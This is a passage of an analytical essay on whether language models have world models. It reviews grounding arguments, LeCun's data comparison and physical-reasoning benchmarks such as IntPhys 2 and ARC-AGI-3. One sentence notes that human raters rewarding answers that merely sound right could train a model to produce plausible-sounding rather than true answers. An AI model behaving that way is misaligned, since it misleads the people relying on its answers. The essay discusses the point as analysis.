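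Today's models are an imperfect test of the prediction because developers also train them on images and on feedback about their answers. Bender and Koller exempt such systems from their argument. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, to the extent that the photographs show what the speakers meant.

One of Bender and Koller's examples is a model that reads all the Java programs on the website GitHub but never sees a program run. They say it could not learn to execute programs, because it lacks the inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller also concede that a model could learn from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize them. But next-token training already rewards a model for predicting the value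 that a test expects, even if its developers have done nothing to help it recognize tests. Recipes and accident reports similarly record what somebody did and what happened. The boundary between form and the world is therefore less sharp than the argument requires.

The semantic argument remains tenable if its defenders give up the prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider an octopus that the castaways never detect. Many people will still feel that its messages mean nothing to it, but no test of its answers could show whether they are right.

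### Which connection matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière find that researchers use "grounding" for five things. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, for example the word "cup" to a cup. Sensorimotor grounding connects a representation to sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a cup. Relational grounding connects words to other words, communicative grounding connects one speaker's use of a word to another's, and epistemic grounding connects statements to a store of facts.

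They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Connecting the word "cup" to an internal image does not explain what makes it an image of a cup, so Harnad's own remedy is incomplete. Relations among words are not enough either, because many different networks of words could be equally coherent. In a mirror image of our world, for instance, people would write the same books, so the books do not determine which side "left" refers to.

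To separate referential from sensorimotor grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds from the preceding ones. The network would have rich links between words, sights and movements. Yet it would have no more direct contact with the world than a language model does, because it too learns from records of other people's experience. They grant that the recordings contain far more about the world than text does, but they treat this as a difference of degree.

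Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference relies on causes and history. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because it cannot misrepresent fire. Certain neurons in the visual system do represent edges. Evolution selected them because their activity tracked edges, so tracking edges became their function, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge fails to perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can similarly give a language model's internal states a function that involves the world. They conclude that a model trained only on text may be referentially grounded, while one that also trains on images may not be. They do not claim that a grounded model understands anything.

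The conclusion depends on what the human raters reward. Rewarding true answers may give the model's states the function of tracking facts. If the raters instead reward answers that sound right, the same process may only give those states the function of producing such answers.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models avoid the grounding problem instead of solving it, since their training text already contains the results of human perception and social life. On this view, a model can use these results without any grounding of its own, and its answers are right where the text describes a subject consistently, accurately and often enough. Even if this is correct, it does not settle whether a language model has a world model in the sense used here, because a predictor that learned P(s'|s,a) entirely from other people's observations can still be accurate.

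### The New York debate

On 24 March 2023, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate titled "Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?" LeCun, the psychologist Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that they do. The philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan argued that they do not.

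In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) reconstructs the critics' argument from two premises, that language models lack senses and that genuine thought requires senses. He rejects the second premise. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a man created floating in empty space, who senses nothing but is still aware that he exists. Chalmers imagines a more extreme case, a being that has never had any senses or mental imagery and thinks only about arithmetic. He finds such a being conceivable, and holds that what is conceivable is possible unless something shows otherwise.

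Some psychologists and philosophers hold that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two", and he thinks the evidence from psychology supports the claim only for some human concepts. He also finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on the body, on action or on the environment, but not that all do. The critics need these claims to hold for all thought, including that of machines.

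Chalmers aims in the paper only to remove one objection and does not argue that language models think. In his slides for the debate, Chalmers (2023) says that a system without senses could not fully understand redness or how to ride a bike. He concludes that language models need sensory grounding for some kinds of understanding, but not for understanding in general or for good enough performance on cognitive tasks. His answer to whether current models understand is "mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, because he thinks that at some point the dispute is only about words.

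Predicting what happens to a cup seems to fall between arithmetic and cycling. Someone can write that a full cup slides off a tray tilted by 30 degrees, and a system could use that statement without ever having felt a tray. But it is hard to convey in words how a waiter's wrist corrects for a wobble.

### LeCun's byte count

LeCun contributes mainly the learning argument to the grounding debate. In the slides for his Brown lecture, *World Models*, he supports it with a calculation comparing the text used to train a language model with what a four-year-old has seen.

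| | Language model | Four-year-old child |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 × 10¹³ tokens of text | 16,000 waking hours (5.76 × 10⁷ seconds) |
| Rate | 3 bytes per token | 2 million optic nerve fibers at about 1 byte per second each |
| Total | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |

A person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through the text. LeCun concludes that the child has seen more data than the model, and elsewhere that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. (The Decoder gives the optic nerve's rate as 20 megabytes per second, which is ten times LeCun's figure and does not fit the total in the same article.)

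The arithmetic is right, but the two totals differ by only about a quarter, and the inputs are rough estimates. The more serious problem is that bytes measure storage rather than information. An hour of looking at a motionless cup comes to 7.2 gigabytes at LeCun's rate, yet "the cup did not move" describes nearly everything that happened. In information theory, an event an observer expected with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits, so an almost certain event conveys almost no information.

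If a good predictor of text needs only 3 bits for the average token instead of 24, the text shrinks to about 1.1 × 10¹³ bytes. If the visual data are compressible by a factor of 100, they shrink to about 1.2 × 10¹² bytes, a tenth the size of the compressed text. If they are compressible only by a factor of 2, they are still five times the size of the compressed text. The retina has already removed some redundancy, since the two optic nerves carry signals from more than 200 million light-sensitive cells. The comparison could go either way, and LeCun's calculation includes no estimate of the redundancy of either source.

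LeCun's case for JEPA makes the raw count even less convincing. He wants a learner to discard details it cannot predict, such as the reflections on a glaze, but his calculation counts them all in the child's favor. Text is closer to the summary he recommends, because writers have already left out most of the details. He could answer that a learner has to find the right summary for itself and needs the raw data to do so. That is a reasonable argument for learning from video, but it depends on what the data contain rather than their size in bytes.

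Two other comparisons suggest that the amount of data is not decisive. According to The Decoder, LeCun says that within a few months, children learn about gravity and learn that hidden objects continue to exist. By LeCun's method, a six-month-old has received at most 1.4 × 10¹³ bytes through the eyes, less than a sixth of a language model's training text. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, but still needed recordings of robots to learn the effects of actions.

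### What writers leave out

Text is a selection from experience, which is both an advantage and a drawback. A table of friction coefficients summarizes more careful experiments than any child will ever see. But writers seldom mention what everybody knows. Bender and Koller note that the phrase "four-legged dogs" is rare because nearly all dogs have four legs. People also write about the cups that fall, not the many that stay where they are. A model that took frequencies in text for frequencies in the world would greatly overestimate how often accidents happen.

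Blind children learn how the world works without visual data, which is a problem for an argument based on the optic nerve. Sascha Brodsky's article for IBM, *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, reports LeCun's calculation and his answer that touch supplies the data for blind children. LeCun gives no figure for touch comparable to the one for vision. If touch carries much less data than vision, a child can learn about the world from much less. Touch may also have an advantage unrelated to the amount of data, because a child who reaches for a cup and knocks it over learns what her own action did.

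LeCun's argument is stronger without the byte count. In an interview transcript reposted by HackerNoon, he says that intelligence needs grounding in some reality and that "the environment is just much richer than what you can express in language." But he adds that this reality could be simulated, which considerably weakens his objection to the newest language models. An agent that runs commands, reads the results and receives rewards for success has learned from the consequences of its actions in a real computer environment. It may still know little about physical objects such as cups, but it no longer learns only from what people wrote.

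### Can a reader reconstruct the world?

Sutskever's claim that text is a projection of the world is a direct reply to the learning argument. In a post about his disagreement with Sutskever, LeCun (2023) said that AI systems ultimately need grounding in reality. Bender and Koller also describe language as a projection, though of what the castaways intend. The dispute is therefore about how much of the original one can recover from the projection.

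Text offers many descriptions of the same events by different people, so a reader can often infer what no single writer recorded. Medical scanners similarly reconstruct an organ from X-ray images taken at many angles, although no single image shows its full shape. But inference cannot recover something that affected none of the descriptions, such as the exact angle at which a particular cup began to slide.

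Coelho Mollo and Millière review several experiments suggesting that a good deal about the world can be recovered from text. Liétard and colleagues (2021) predicted the coordinates of cities and countries from language models' internal representations and did better than chance with every model they tested, especially the larger ones. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 small grids of text characters and a few examples of which positions count as "left" or "north". GPT-3 applied these words correctly to new grids and also handled related directions missing from the examples. It succeeded even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, so it was probably not repeating memorized answers. Smaller models failed to generalize in this way.

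In the same study, GPT-3 was given the numerical codes for some colors and produced good codes for others. Tables of color codes are common on the internet, so this result is less informative than the rotated-grid result. Still, both fit Harnad's idea of indirect grounding. The model seems to have learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and a few examples were enough to connect them all to a particular space. One demonstration of "left" solves the mirror-image problem in the same way, by settling which side is which.

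The evidence is less favorable for knowledge that depends on the senses and the body. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of concepts with those of models that had learned from language alone or from language and images. The models could match people's ratings of emotion, salience and how easily a thing is visualized, apparently without much need for sensory experience. The match was much poorer for how things look, sound and feel, and for what people do with them, when the models had learned only from language. According to the paper, adding more sensory input may not improve the match in proportion, and partial access to the senses could be enough.

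*The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 study with a similar pattern. That study used two large collections of human word ratings, the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, and found that models agreed strongly with people on dimensions unrelated to the senses but less on sensory and motor ones. *The Grounding Gap* itself repeated two earlier experiments in which people listed properties of abstract nouns and named many sensations, feelings and social situations. It tested 21 language models and found a large and consistent gap between their answers and people's. However, it also found features related to the same sensory, emotional and social dimensions in the activations of Google's Gemma models. The models thus had some of the relevant information, even though their lists differed from people's.

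None of these experiments isolates the effect of images, because commercial models with and without image training usually also differ in size, text and later training. A clean test would train two models of the same size on the same text and give only one of them images. The ratings also measure how closely a model's concepts resemble ours, not how well it predicts events. A model could rate the hand's role in our concept of a cup too low and still predict correctly that a cup falls when someone lets go of it.

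In his 2023 slides, Chalmers looked at performance instead. He noted that researchers had once expected models trained on images to reason better than text-only models, but training on images sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all. He took this as some evidence against the view that thought requires sensation. The models he compared are now several generations old, and the result covers only tasks that both kinds of model could attempt, which excludes most tasks involving physical objects.

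### What image and video input changes

Most leading models now accept images, so they no longer have only form to learn from. To show what a text-only model could not do, Bender and Koller used, among other tests, a photograph and the question of how many dogs in it were jumping. A model trained on captioned images can attempt this. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers responds to the objection that language models lack senses by arguing that models trained on images already have elements of sensory grounding, and that models trained to control robots also have elements of bodily grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an image encoder provides sensorimotor grounding but does not guarantee referential grounding.

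Images also weaken the learning argument, because they show much that nobody bothers to write down. But a model that takes in images and produces only words isn't trained directly to predict what happens next in a scene. It learns from a picture whatever helps it predict the accompanying text. Predicting a caption such as "a waiter carrying a tray" does little to teach it where the cup on the tray will be a second later.

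Developers could train the same kind of network on video by cutting the frames into patches, turning the patches into tokens and training it to predict the next ones. LeCun discusses this idea with James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026). He says a language model can list a probability for every word in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to produce a useful distribution over all possible video frames. He adds that attempts to "tokenize the world" don't work that well. In the Brown slides he writes, more categorically, that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data.

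The number of possibilities cannot be the whole problem. A grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. A text of 5,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰, and language models handle these by predicting one token at a time. Images can be predicted the same way, one patch at a time.

LeCun's stronger point is that most of what happens in a video is unpredictable and unimportant. Suppose one second of video takes 100,000 bits to record, nearly all of them for flicker, texture and camera noise, and only one for whether a cup falls. A model that learns to predict every fall improves its score by a thousandth of one percent. Training therefore does little to teach it about cups until it has learned to predict whatever flicker is predictable. In the sentence "He tilted the tray and the cup fell", by contrast, the outcome is one word in eight.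 This would explain why next-token prediction works so much better for text than for video, and why LeCun wants models to make predictions in a representation that omits the noise.

He also shows that predicting pixels directly gives blurry results. If a cup is equally likely to fall to the left or to the right, a predictor that must give a single answer minimizes its average error by drawing a faint cup on each side. A model that predicts probabilities and draws one outcome at random, as language models do, avoids this problem. It still wastes effort on noise, which makes learning harder but not impossible. A larger network with more video might learn about the cup anyway, and a tokenizer that discards some of the noise beforehand would help. The argument about noise gives a reason to expect that JEPA learns physical regularities with less data and computation, but whether it does is an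 empirical question.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The competence theorem assumes a set of states and an agent that can tell which one it is in. It does not explain what makes a state such as "full cup near the edge" about a cup. Suppose a card game had exactly the same transition probabilities as the restaurant, with a card for every position of the cup and a move for every action. The proof would apply equally to both, and the observer would extract the same numbers. The theorem therefore cannot show what an agent's representations refer to, so it does not answer the semantic argument. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the difference between the restaurant and the card game would come from the agent's causal connections and training history, neither of which appears in the proof.

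The theorem is more relevant to the learning argument, because it applies to an agent regardless of where the agent learned. Suppose a model trained only on text controlled a robot waiter and kept its regret low on deep goals, in a restaurant that met the theorem's other conditions. Its policy would have to encode how cups and trays behave there. If it succeeded from the start, it could only have learned this from text, and the learning argument would be wrong about that restaurant. Success in a restaurant simulated in text would not refute the argument, since the model might know the simulator's rules and still misjudge a real tray. If the model had also trained on video and recorded movements, its success would show that a language model can learn how cups behave, but not that text is enough.

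LeCun can also use the theorem to support his argument. If text leaves out a transition probability that some goals depend on, a model trained only on text cannot be reliably competent at those goals. The theorem does not determine which transitions text leaves out.

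## Failures on physical and spatial tasks

If writers leave out much of what people know about moving objects, systems that learned mostly from text should do badly at physical tasks. Critics say that they do, and argue as follows:

1. A system with a model of the physical world could manage tasks that a child or a cat manages.
2. Language models fail at such tasks.
3. Language models therefore have no model of the physical world.

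In his Brown slides, *World Models*, LeCun asks why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear the dinner table, or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice as a 17-year-old can. He writes that any ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without training, and that any house cat can plan highly complex actions. The Korea Times quotes him making the same comparison in Seoul, where he added that there are still no "level five" cars, which would drive themselves everywhere without human help.

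He links these examples to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. But the paradox weakens his first premise, because a machine may fail at a task that is easy for a child without lacking anything elementary.

A robot can also fail a physical task for several reasons. For example, a robot waiter may spill a full cup because its world model doesn't include the fact that cups slide off tilted trays. Or the model may include this, but the robot may misread the tray's angle from its camera image or be unable to hold its wrist steady. It may perceive and move well but plan a route through a crowded doorway. The test may also be at fault, for example if the experimenter erased the robot's memory after every step. Only the first explanation, a gap in the world model, fits the critics' conclusion.

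One of LeCun's earlier examples can be tested with text alone. In a 2022 interview with Fridman, he said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, because everybody knows it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering what happens to the object. The example was on the internet by then, so a correct answer to that exact question proves little. But a reader can also infer the answer from descriptions of trays, carts and trucks. LeCun underestimated how much a model can work out from text that never states the point directly. The tests that critics now cite mostly use video, robots or unfamiliar games.

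### Impossible events on video

Developmental psychologists show infants an impossible event, such as a toy passing through a wall, and measure whether they look at it longer than at a possible one. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to test AI systems. Its 1,416 computer-generated videos concern four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and cannot pass through one another.

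The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. When a brick is in the way, the ball bounces off it in the possible video and continues as before in the impossible one. When there is no brick, the ball continues in the possible video and changes direction for no reason in the impossible one. Each motion of the ball is therefore possible in one video and impossible in another, so a system that looks only at the ball, or only at the brick, gets half of the videos right.

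Three people rated each video. Multimodal language models, which take in images or video as well as text, had to say whether each video was plausible. For systems that predict video, such as LeCun's V-JEPA models, the researchers measured the prediction error and treated a larger error as greater surprise. They also reported most of the systems' scores on the original IntPhys, an older test with much simpler scenes.

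| System | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

No system did much better than chance on IntPhys 2, where guessing gives 50%. The main-set scores are also inflated, since they are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. On the held-out set of 344 videos, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, apparently by comparing the two videos in each of 172 pairs. Guessing on that many pairs would usually give between about 42% and 58%, so the score could be luck. The prediction-based systems did even worse when they had to judge one video at a time, which is how people were tested.

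Seeing too few frames does not seem to explain the language models' failures. Gemini's interface took in only one frame per second, so the researchers lengthened the videos to get more frames into the model. Most models did worse with more frames, which suggests that they could not use them. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) also suggests a problem within the models, namely that their visual and language parts are poorly aligned. The largest multimodal models it tested reached at most 52% on IntPhys 2. When asked to describe simple videos, the models often left out events or invented them.

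A model that misdescribes a video may still have learned that a ball cannot roll through a brick. Researchers could test this by describing the same events in words and asking the model whether they are possible. If the model succeeds with the description but fails with the video, it has a perception problem. If it fails with both, it probably lacks the knowledge, at least in a usable form.

These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. Developers can score newer models on the held-out videos only through Meta's *Leaderboard*. Meta keeps the answers private, which makes it harder for them to leak into training data.

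V-JEPA's results show why failure on IntPhys 2 does not prove that a model knows nothing about physics. V-JEPA scored 98% on the simple scenes of the older test, so it must have learned something about how objects behave, yet it scored close to chance on the realistic scenes of IntPhys 2. Bordes and colleagues suggest that one reason is memory, because objects stay hidden for longer in the new test. LeCun's slides cite earlier results as a sign that V-JEPA has acquired "some level of common sense." If he keeps that view despite the later scores, he has to allow that a language model might also know more than its score suggests. The older test favors his approach over Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored near chance on it. But it does not show that a world model must avoid generating video, since Cosmos, a generative system, scored within two points of V-JEPA 2.

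### What a JEPA's surprise measures

Scoring a system by its surprise, or prediction error, relies on an assumption. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states that if a model's predictions capture real physical principles, its errors should be smaller on possible videos than on impossible ones. But errors can also be large because a scene is complicated, or small because little happens in it.

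*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) separated these possibilities with videos of a falling ball. Some videos had a solid platform below the ball, and others had a platform with a gap. With each kind of platform, the ball either stopped at the platform's height or fell past it. Stopping was physically possible only if the platform was solid, and falling past only if there was a gap.

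V-JEPA 2 made larger errors on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. Over the gap, where stopping was impossible, this looked like an understanding of physics. But on the platform, where the ball should have stopped, the impossible event gave the smaller error, so the score depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether the movement was possible.

Hristov and colleagues then set an error threshold above which a video would count as impossible, and applied it to new videos. The threshold correctly classified 81% of the videos with a gap but only 27% of those with a platform. It also marked about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. Average accuracy was 54%, which does not show how much the errors varied by type of video.

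The same paper reports two more results for a smaller version of V-JEPA 2, tested on videos of colliding objects. Replacing a clip with a single repeated frame, so that nothing moved, usually raised the prediction error. Shifting the colors throughout a clip lowered it. One would expect neither result if prediction error measured physical surprise.

Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell possible events from impossible ones using only the network's activations, instead of relying on surprise. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2 classified 57.9% of the IntPhys 2 videos correctly, compared with 49.2% for VideoMAE2, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels. The same kind of probe identified with 98% accuracy which of four color and lighting versions of a video V-JEPA 2 had been given. V-JEPA 2 therefore still stores much of the irrelevant appearance that LeCun wants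 world models to leave out.

Other probes give different results. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compares several kinds of probe on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2 scored 41% with a linear probe and 78% with one that could relate different moments of the video. With the second kind, the pixel-reconstructing VideoMAE scored 76% and the newer V-JEPA 2.1 only 61%. These percentages are not comparable with those above, because the scoring must be stricter here. V-JEPA 2 scored only 18% with a single frame, well below a coin flip. All the scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test had only 51 cases and that V-JEPA 2's lead over VideoMAE would be one case. A powerful probe may also learn part of the task during its own training.

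*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found little difference between system designs. Its probes classified single videos from IntPhys 2 correctly about 55% to 68% of the time for every system tested. The systems included V-JEPA 2 and three video generators, and LeCun says such generators should not count as world models. The generators did slightly better on whether objects can pass through one another, while V-JEPA 2 and similar encoders did slightly better on whether objects keep their shape.

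*Time-JEPA* (2026) reports that the original V-JEPA scored 50.7% on GRASP, another test of possible and impossible events, over 2,048 pairs of videos. Guessing would score 50%. Further training on video raised the score to 55.6%, and a version that also learned from physical measurements over time reached 57.8%. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the original IntPhys did not carry over to a different set of simple scenes with a different scoring procedure.

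JEPA systems that take actions as input do better at predicting the effects of actions, the ability that matters most for a world model. LeWorldModel, which LeCun presented at Brown, predicts what a simple simulated scene will look like after an action. Hristov and colleagues gave it the right action, no action or the reverse action and compared its predictions with the true outcome. Its error rose when the action was wrong, and so did the errors of two similar systems, so all three use the action in their predictions. Their errors also rose when the colors changed but the physical situation did not.

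### Finding one's way around a room

VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding with videos filmed while walking through indoor spaces. After watching a video, a model answers questions about the sizes of objects, the distances between them, the direction from one to another or the turns on a route. Numerical answers get partial credit for being close. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports results by question type.

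| Question | People | Most common answer | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 60.4 | 29.9 | 73.3 |
| Size of a room | 45.9 | 33.1 | 47.5 |
| Distance in meters | 47.0 | 32.0 | 34.5 |
| Number of objects | 94.3 | 62.1 | 53.3 |
| Order of appearance | 100.0 | 25.2 | 68.9 |
| Which object is closer | 94.7 | 25.1 | 63.7 |
| Planning a route | 95.8 | 28.4 | 50.3 |
| Direction of an object | 95.8 | 47.9 | 48.7 |

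The middle column shows what someone would score by always giving the most common answer. People averaged 79.2 overall and GPT-5 averaged 55.0.

GPT-5 estimated the size of objects better than people did, a task where it helps to know the usual size of a sofa or refrigerator. On questions about direction, where general knowledge doesn't help and the viewer has to build a map from the video, it did no better than always giving the most common answer. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with more than 3,300 questions that require numerical answers about moving objects. Vision-language models relied more on remembered facts than on the video. Fei-Fei Li, who also thinks that language is not enough, co-wrote the paper.

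Progress has been uneven. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 34.0 overall, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher overall than Gemini 1.5 Pro (52.7 compared with 45.4) but lower on directions (42.4 compared with 46.3).

Models also scored well below people on other spatial tests. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) used a task from SpatialViz, a test of spatial visualization, on which people score about 79%. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 36%, and GPT-5.2 later reached 50%. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) compared 27 models with 11 people who each answered all 8,000 questions about videos. The best model scored 33 percentage points below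 the human average.

These results support the critics better than IntPhys 2 does. GPT-5's success with sizes shows that it could process the video and interpret the questions, so a general failure of vision cannot explain why it scored at chance on directions. It seems to have lacked a usable map of the room. But such a map describes only the present state, and a model that cannot locate the door may still be able to predict what happens to a falling cup. The newest model in these comparisons, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the results do not show whether current models have the same weakness.

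### Robots and cars

A vision-language model that controls a robot receives camera images and an instruction, then either outputs movements directly or sends a plan to a separate controller. LeCun is right that such robots do not clear tables as well as a ten-year-old. But a ten-year-old has touch-sensitive hands and years of practice at holding things, so the robot's failure could come from its body, cameras or controller rather than from the lack of a world model.

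A person can test whether hardware is to blame for a robot's failure by steering the same robot, using only its cameras and grippers. If the person can complete the task, such as clearing a table, the hardware is good enough and the fault lies in the software. People already steer robots through household chores, and developers use the recordings as training data, so weak hardware is unlikely to be the whole explanation. There are several possible faults in the software. For example, a large network that writes out its reasoning may be too slow to adjust a grip many times a second, even if the network correctly predicts that a plate is about to slip.

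LeCun's comparison also counts against his own approach. His claim that no robot can do what an untrained ten-year-old can also covers robots that plan with JEPA. V-JEPA 2 has guided robot arms in picking up and placing objects, and LeCun's slides show planning results for LeWorldModel and for DINO-WM, which uses a different kind of image encoder. These results are progress toward a robot that clears tables, but they don't complete the task he sets for language models. If failing at that task proved that a system has no world model, JEPA systems would have none either.

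The driving example combines two standards. A level-five car has to drive well everywhere, while the teenager's 20 hours are about how quickly someone learns to drive. A car could meet either standard without meeting the other. The teenager also starts with 17 years of experience seeing, walking and avoiding things, so the 20 hours are only the last part of the training. LeCun would answer that language models lack this earlier experience. That may be true, but then the example depends on his argument about learning from the senses and isn't independent evidence for it.

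### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that come with no instructions. A player must find out by trial what each action does, work out the goal, and reach it in as few moves as possible. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says agents must turn what they observe into a model that predicts what will happen next. Human testers with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games.

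Models get a separate score for every level. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the standard for each game is the second-best of ten first-time human players. A model that completes a level gets

(number of human actions / number of model actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An ordinary human player would therefore not score 100% either, even after solving every game.

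Language models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. In ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A critic could reasonably have said then that language models, unlike people, cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar world within minutes.

That changed within six months. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, lists scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. A player who finished every level with 26% more actions than the human standard would score about 63%.

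Some of the early failures came from how the test was run. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and decides what the model can remember. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. With a harness that kept the reasoning and summarized older material, OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% instead of 7.8%. (OpenAI's headline claims only a threefold increase, so the two figures may not cover the same games.) OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that no leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. The model's parameters were the same with both harnesses, so its failure with the official one could not have shown that it was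 incapable of learning the game.

Astra also does much better when it can keep its reasoning. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%. Thinking longer before each move raised the Standard score from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while the Provider Adapter score was already above 98% at medium effort.

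A harness can also hide a model's weaknesses. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-written harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. On the public practice games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% for a harness whose designers built in as much human intelligence as they could. In such cases, much of the knowledge of the game comes from the programmers. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore rejects harnesses designed for the test but accepts general settings available to every user, such as those OpenAI switched on.

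ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. ARC Prize calls the results "compact symbolic world models". Rules that specify what each action changes are a transition function, though Astra worked these out during the game rather than learning them in training. The same leaderboard lists DreamTeam, a system in which several agents build and revise a world model as a runnable program. It scored 38.1% on the practice games in May, when language models on their own still did very badly on the official test.

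The gains may be narrower than they appear. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

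LeCun can also object that these games are more like code than like physical tasks such as working in a kitchen. They take place on a small grid, players move in turns, and nothing slips or spills. That is true, but success at them still counts against the claim that a system that writes one token at a time cannot learn what its actions do in an unfamiliar environment. By September, results had shown that it was wrong to infer this inability from the scores of March 2026.

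### The verdict

The competence theorem does not refute this argument, because it assumes that the agent succeeds. It implies that an agent without an accurate model will fail at some task, but not that every agent that fails lacks a model. V-JEPA scored 98% on simple scenes and 54% on realistic ones, which shows that a system may represent a lot about objects and still fail a test about them.

Defenders of language models cannot use success in one area to explain away failure in another. Lu and colleagues note that an agent can be completely wrong about things its tasks do not depend on. An agent with low regret at writing code must know what its commands do to files, but it can be wrong about plates. GPT-6 Astra's results in grid games therefore do not show that it could predict what happens to a cup on a tilted tray. ARC-AGI-3 also does not measure regret.

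The critics need failures for which other explanations have been ruled out. GPT-5's inability to tell directions in a room comes closest, but it concerns a map of the present state, and the model dates from August 2025. The early scores on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to be equally strong evidence, but much of that failure disappeared when the model could remember its own reasoning.

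## Whether an implicit model counts as a genuine one

Meeting the competence theorem's standard would not end the dispute either. Suppose a language model runs a simulated restaurant well enough to meet it, and an observer works out from the model's choices how likely a cup is to fall from a tilted tray. A critic can accept all this and still deny that the system has a genuine world model, arguing that the observer, rather than the system, worked out the probability.

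### A lookup table that passes the test

An agent could consist of a very large table in which each row contains a history, a goal and an action. Engineers with a perfect simulator could fill in the action an optimal agent would take, so that the table's failure rate is zero. To act, the agent would find the row that matches its history and goal and carry out the action listed there, without predicting anything.

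The theorem applies to this agent too. In the earlier example, the agent tilts the tray first to aim for at most k falls in ten tries, or holds it level to aim for more. With a 0.7 chance of a fall, the table lists "hold level" for k = 0 to 6 and "tilt" for k = 7 to 10, so an observer again recovers about 7/10. The number 0.7 appears nowhere in the table, but the row where the entries switch encodes it, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer encodes a temperature.

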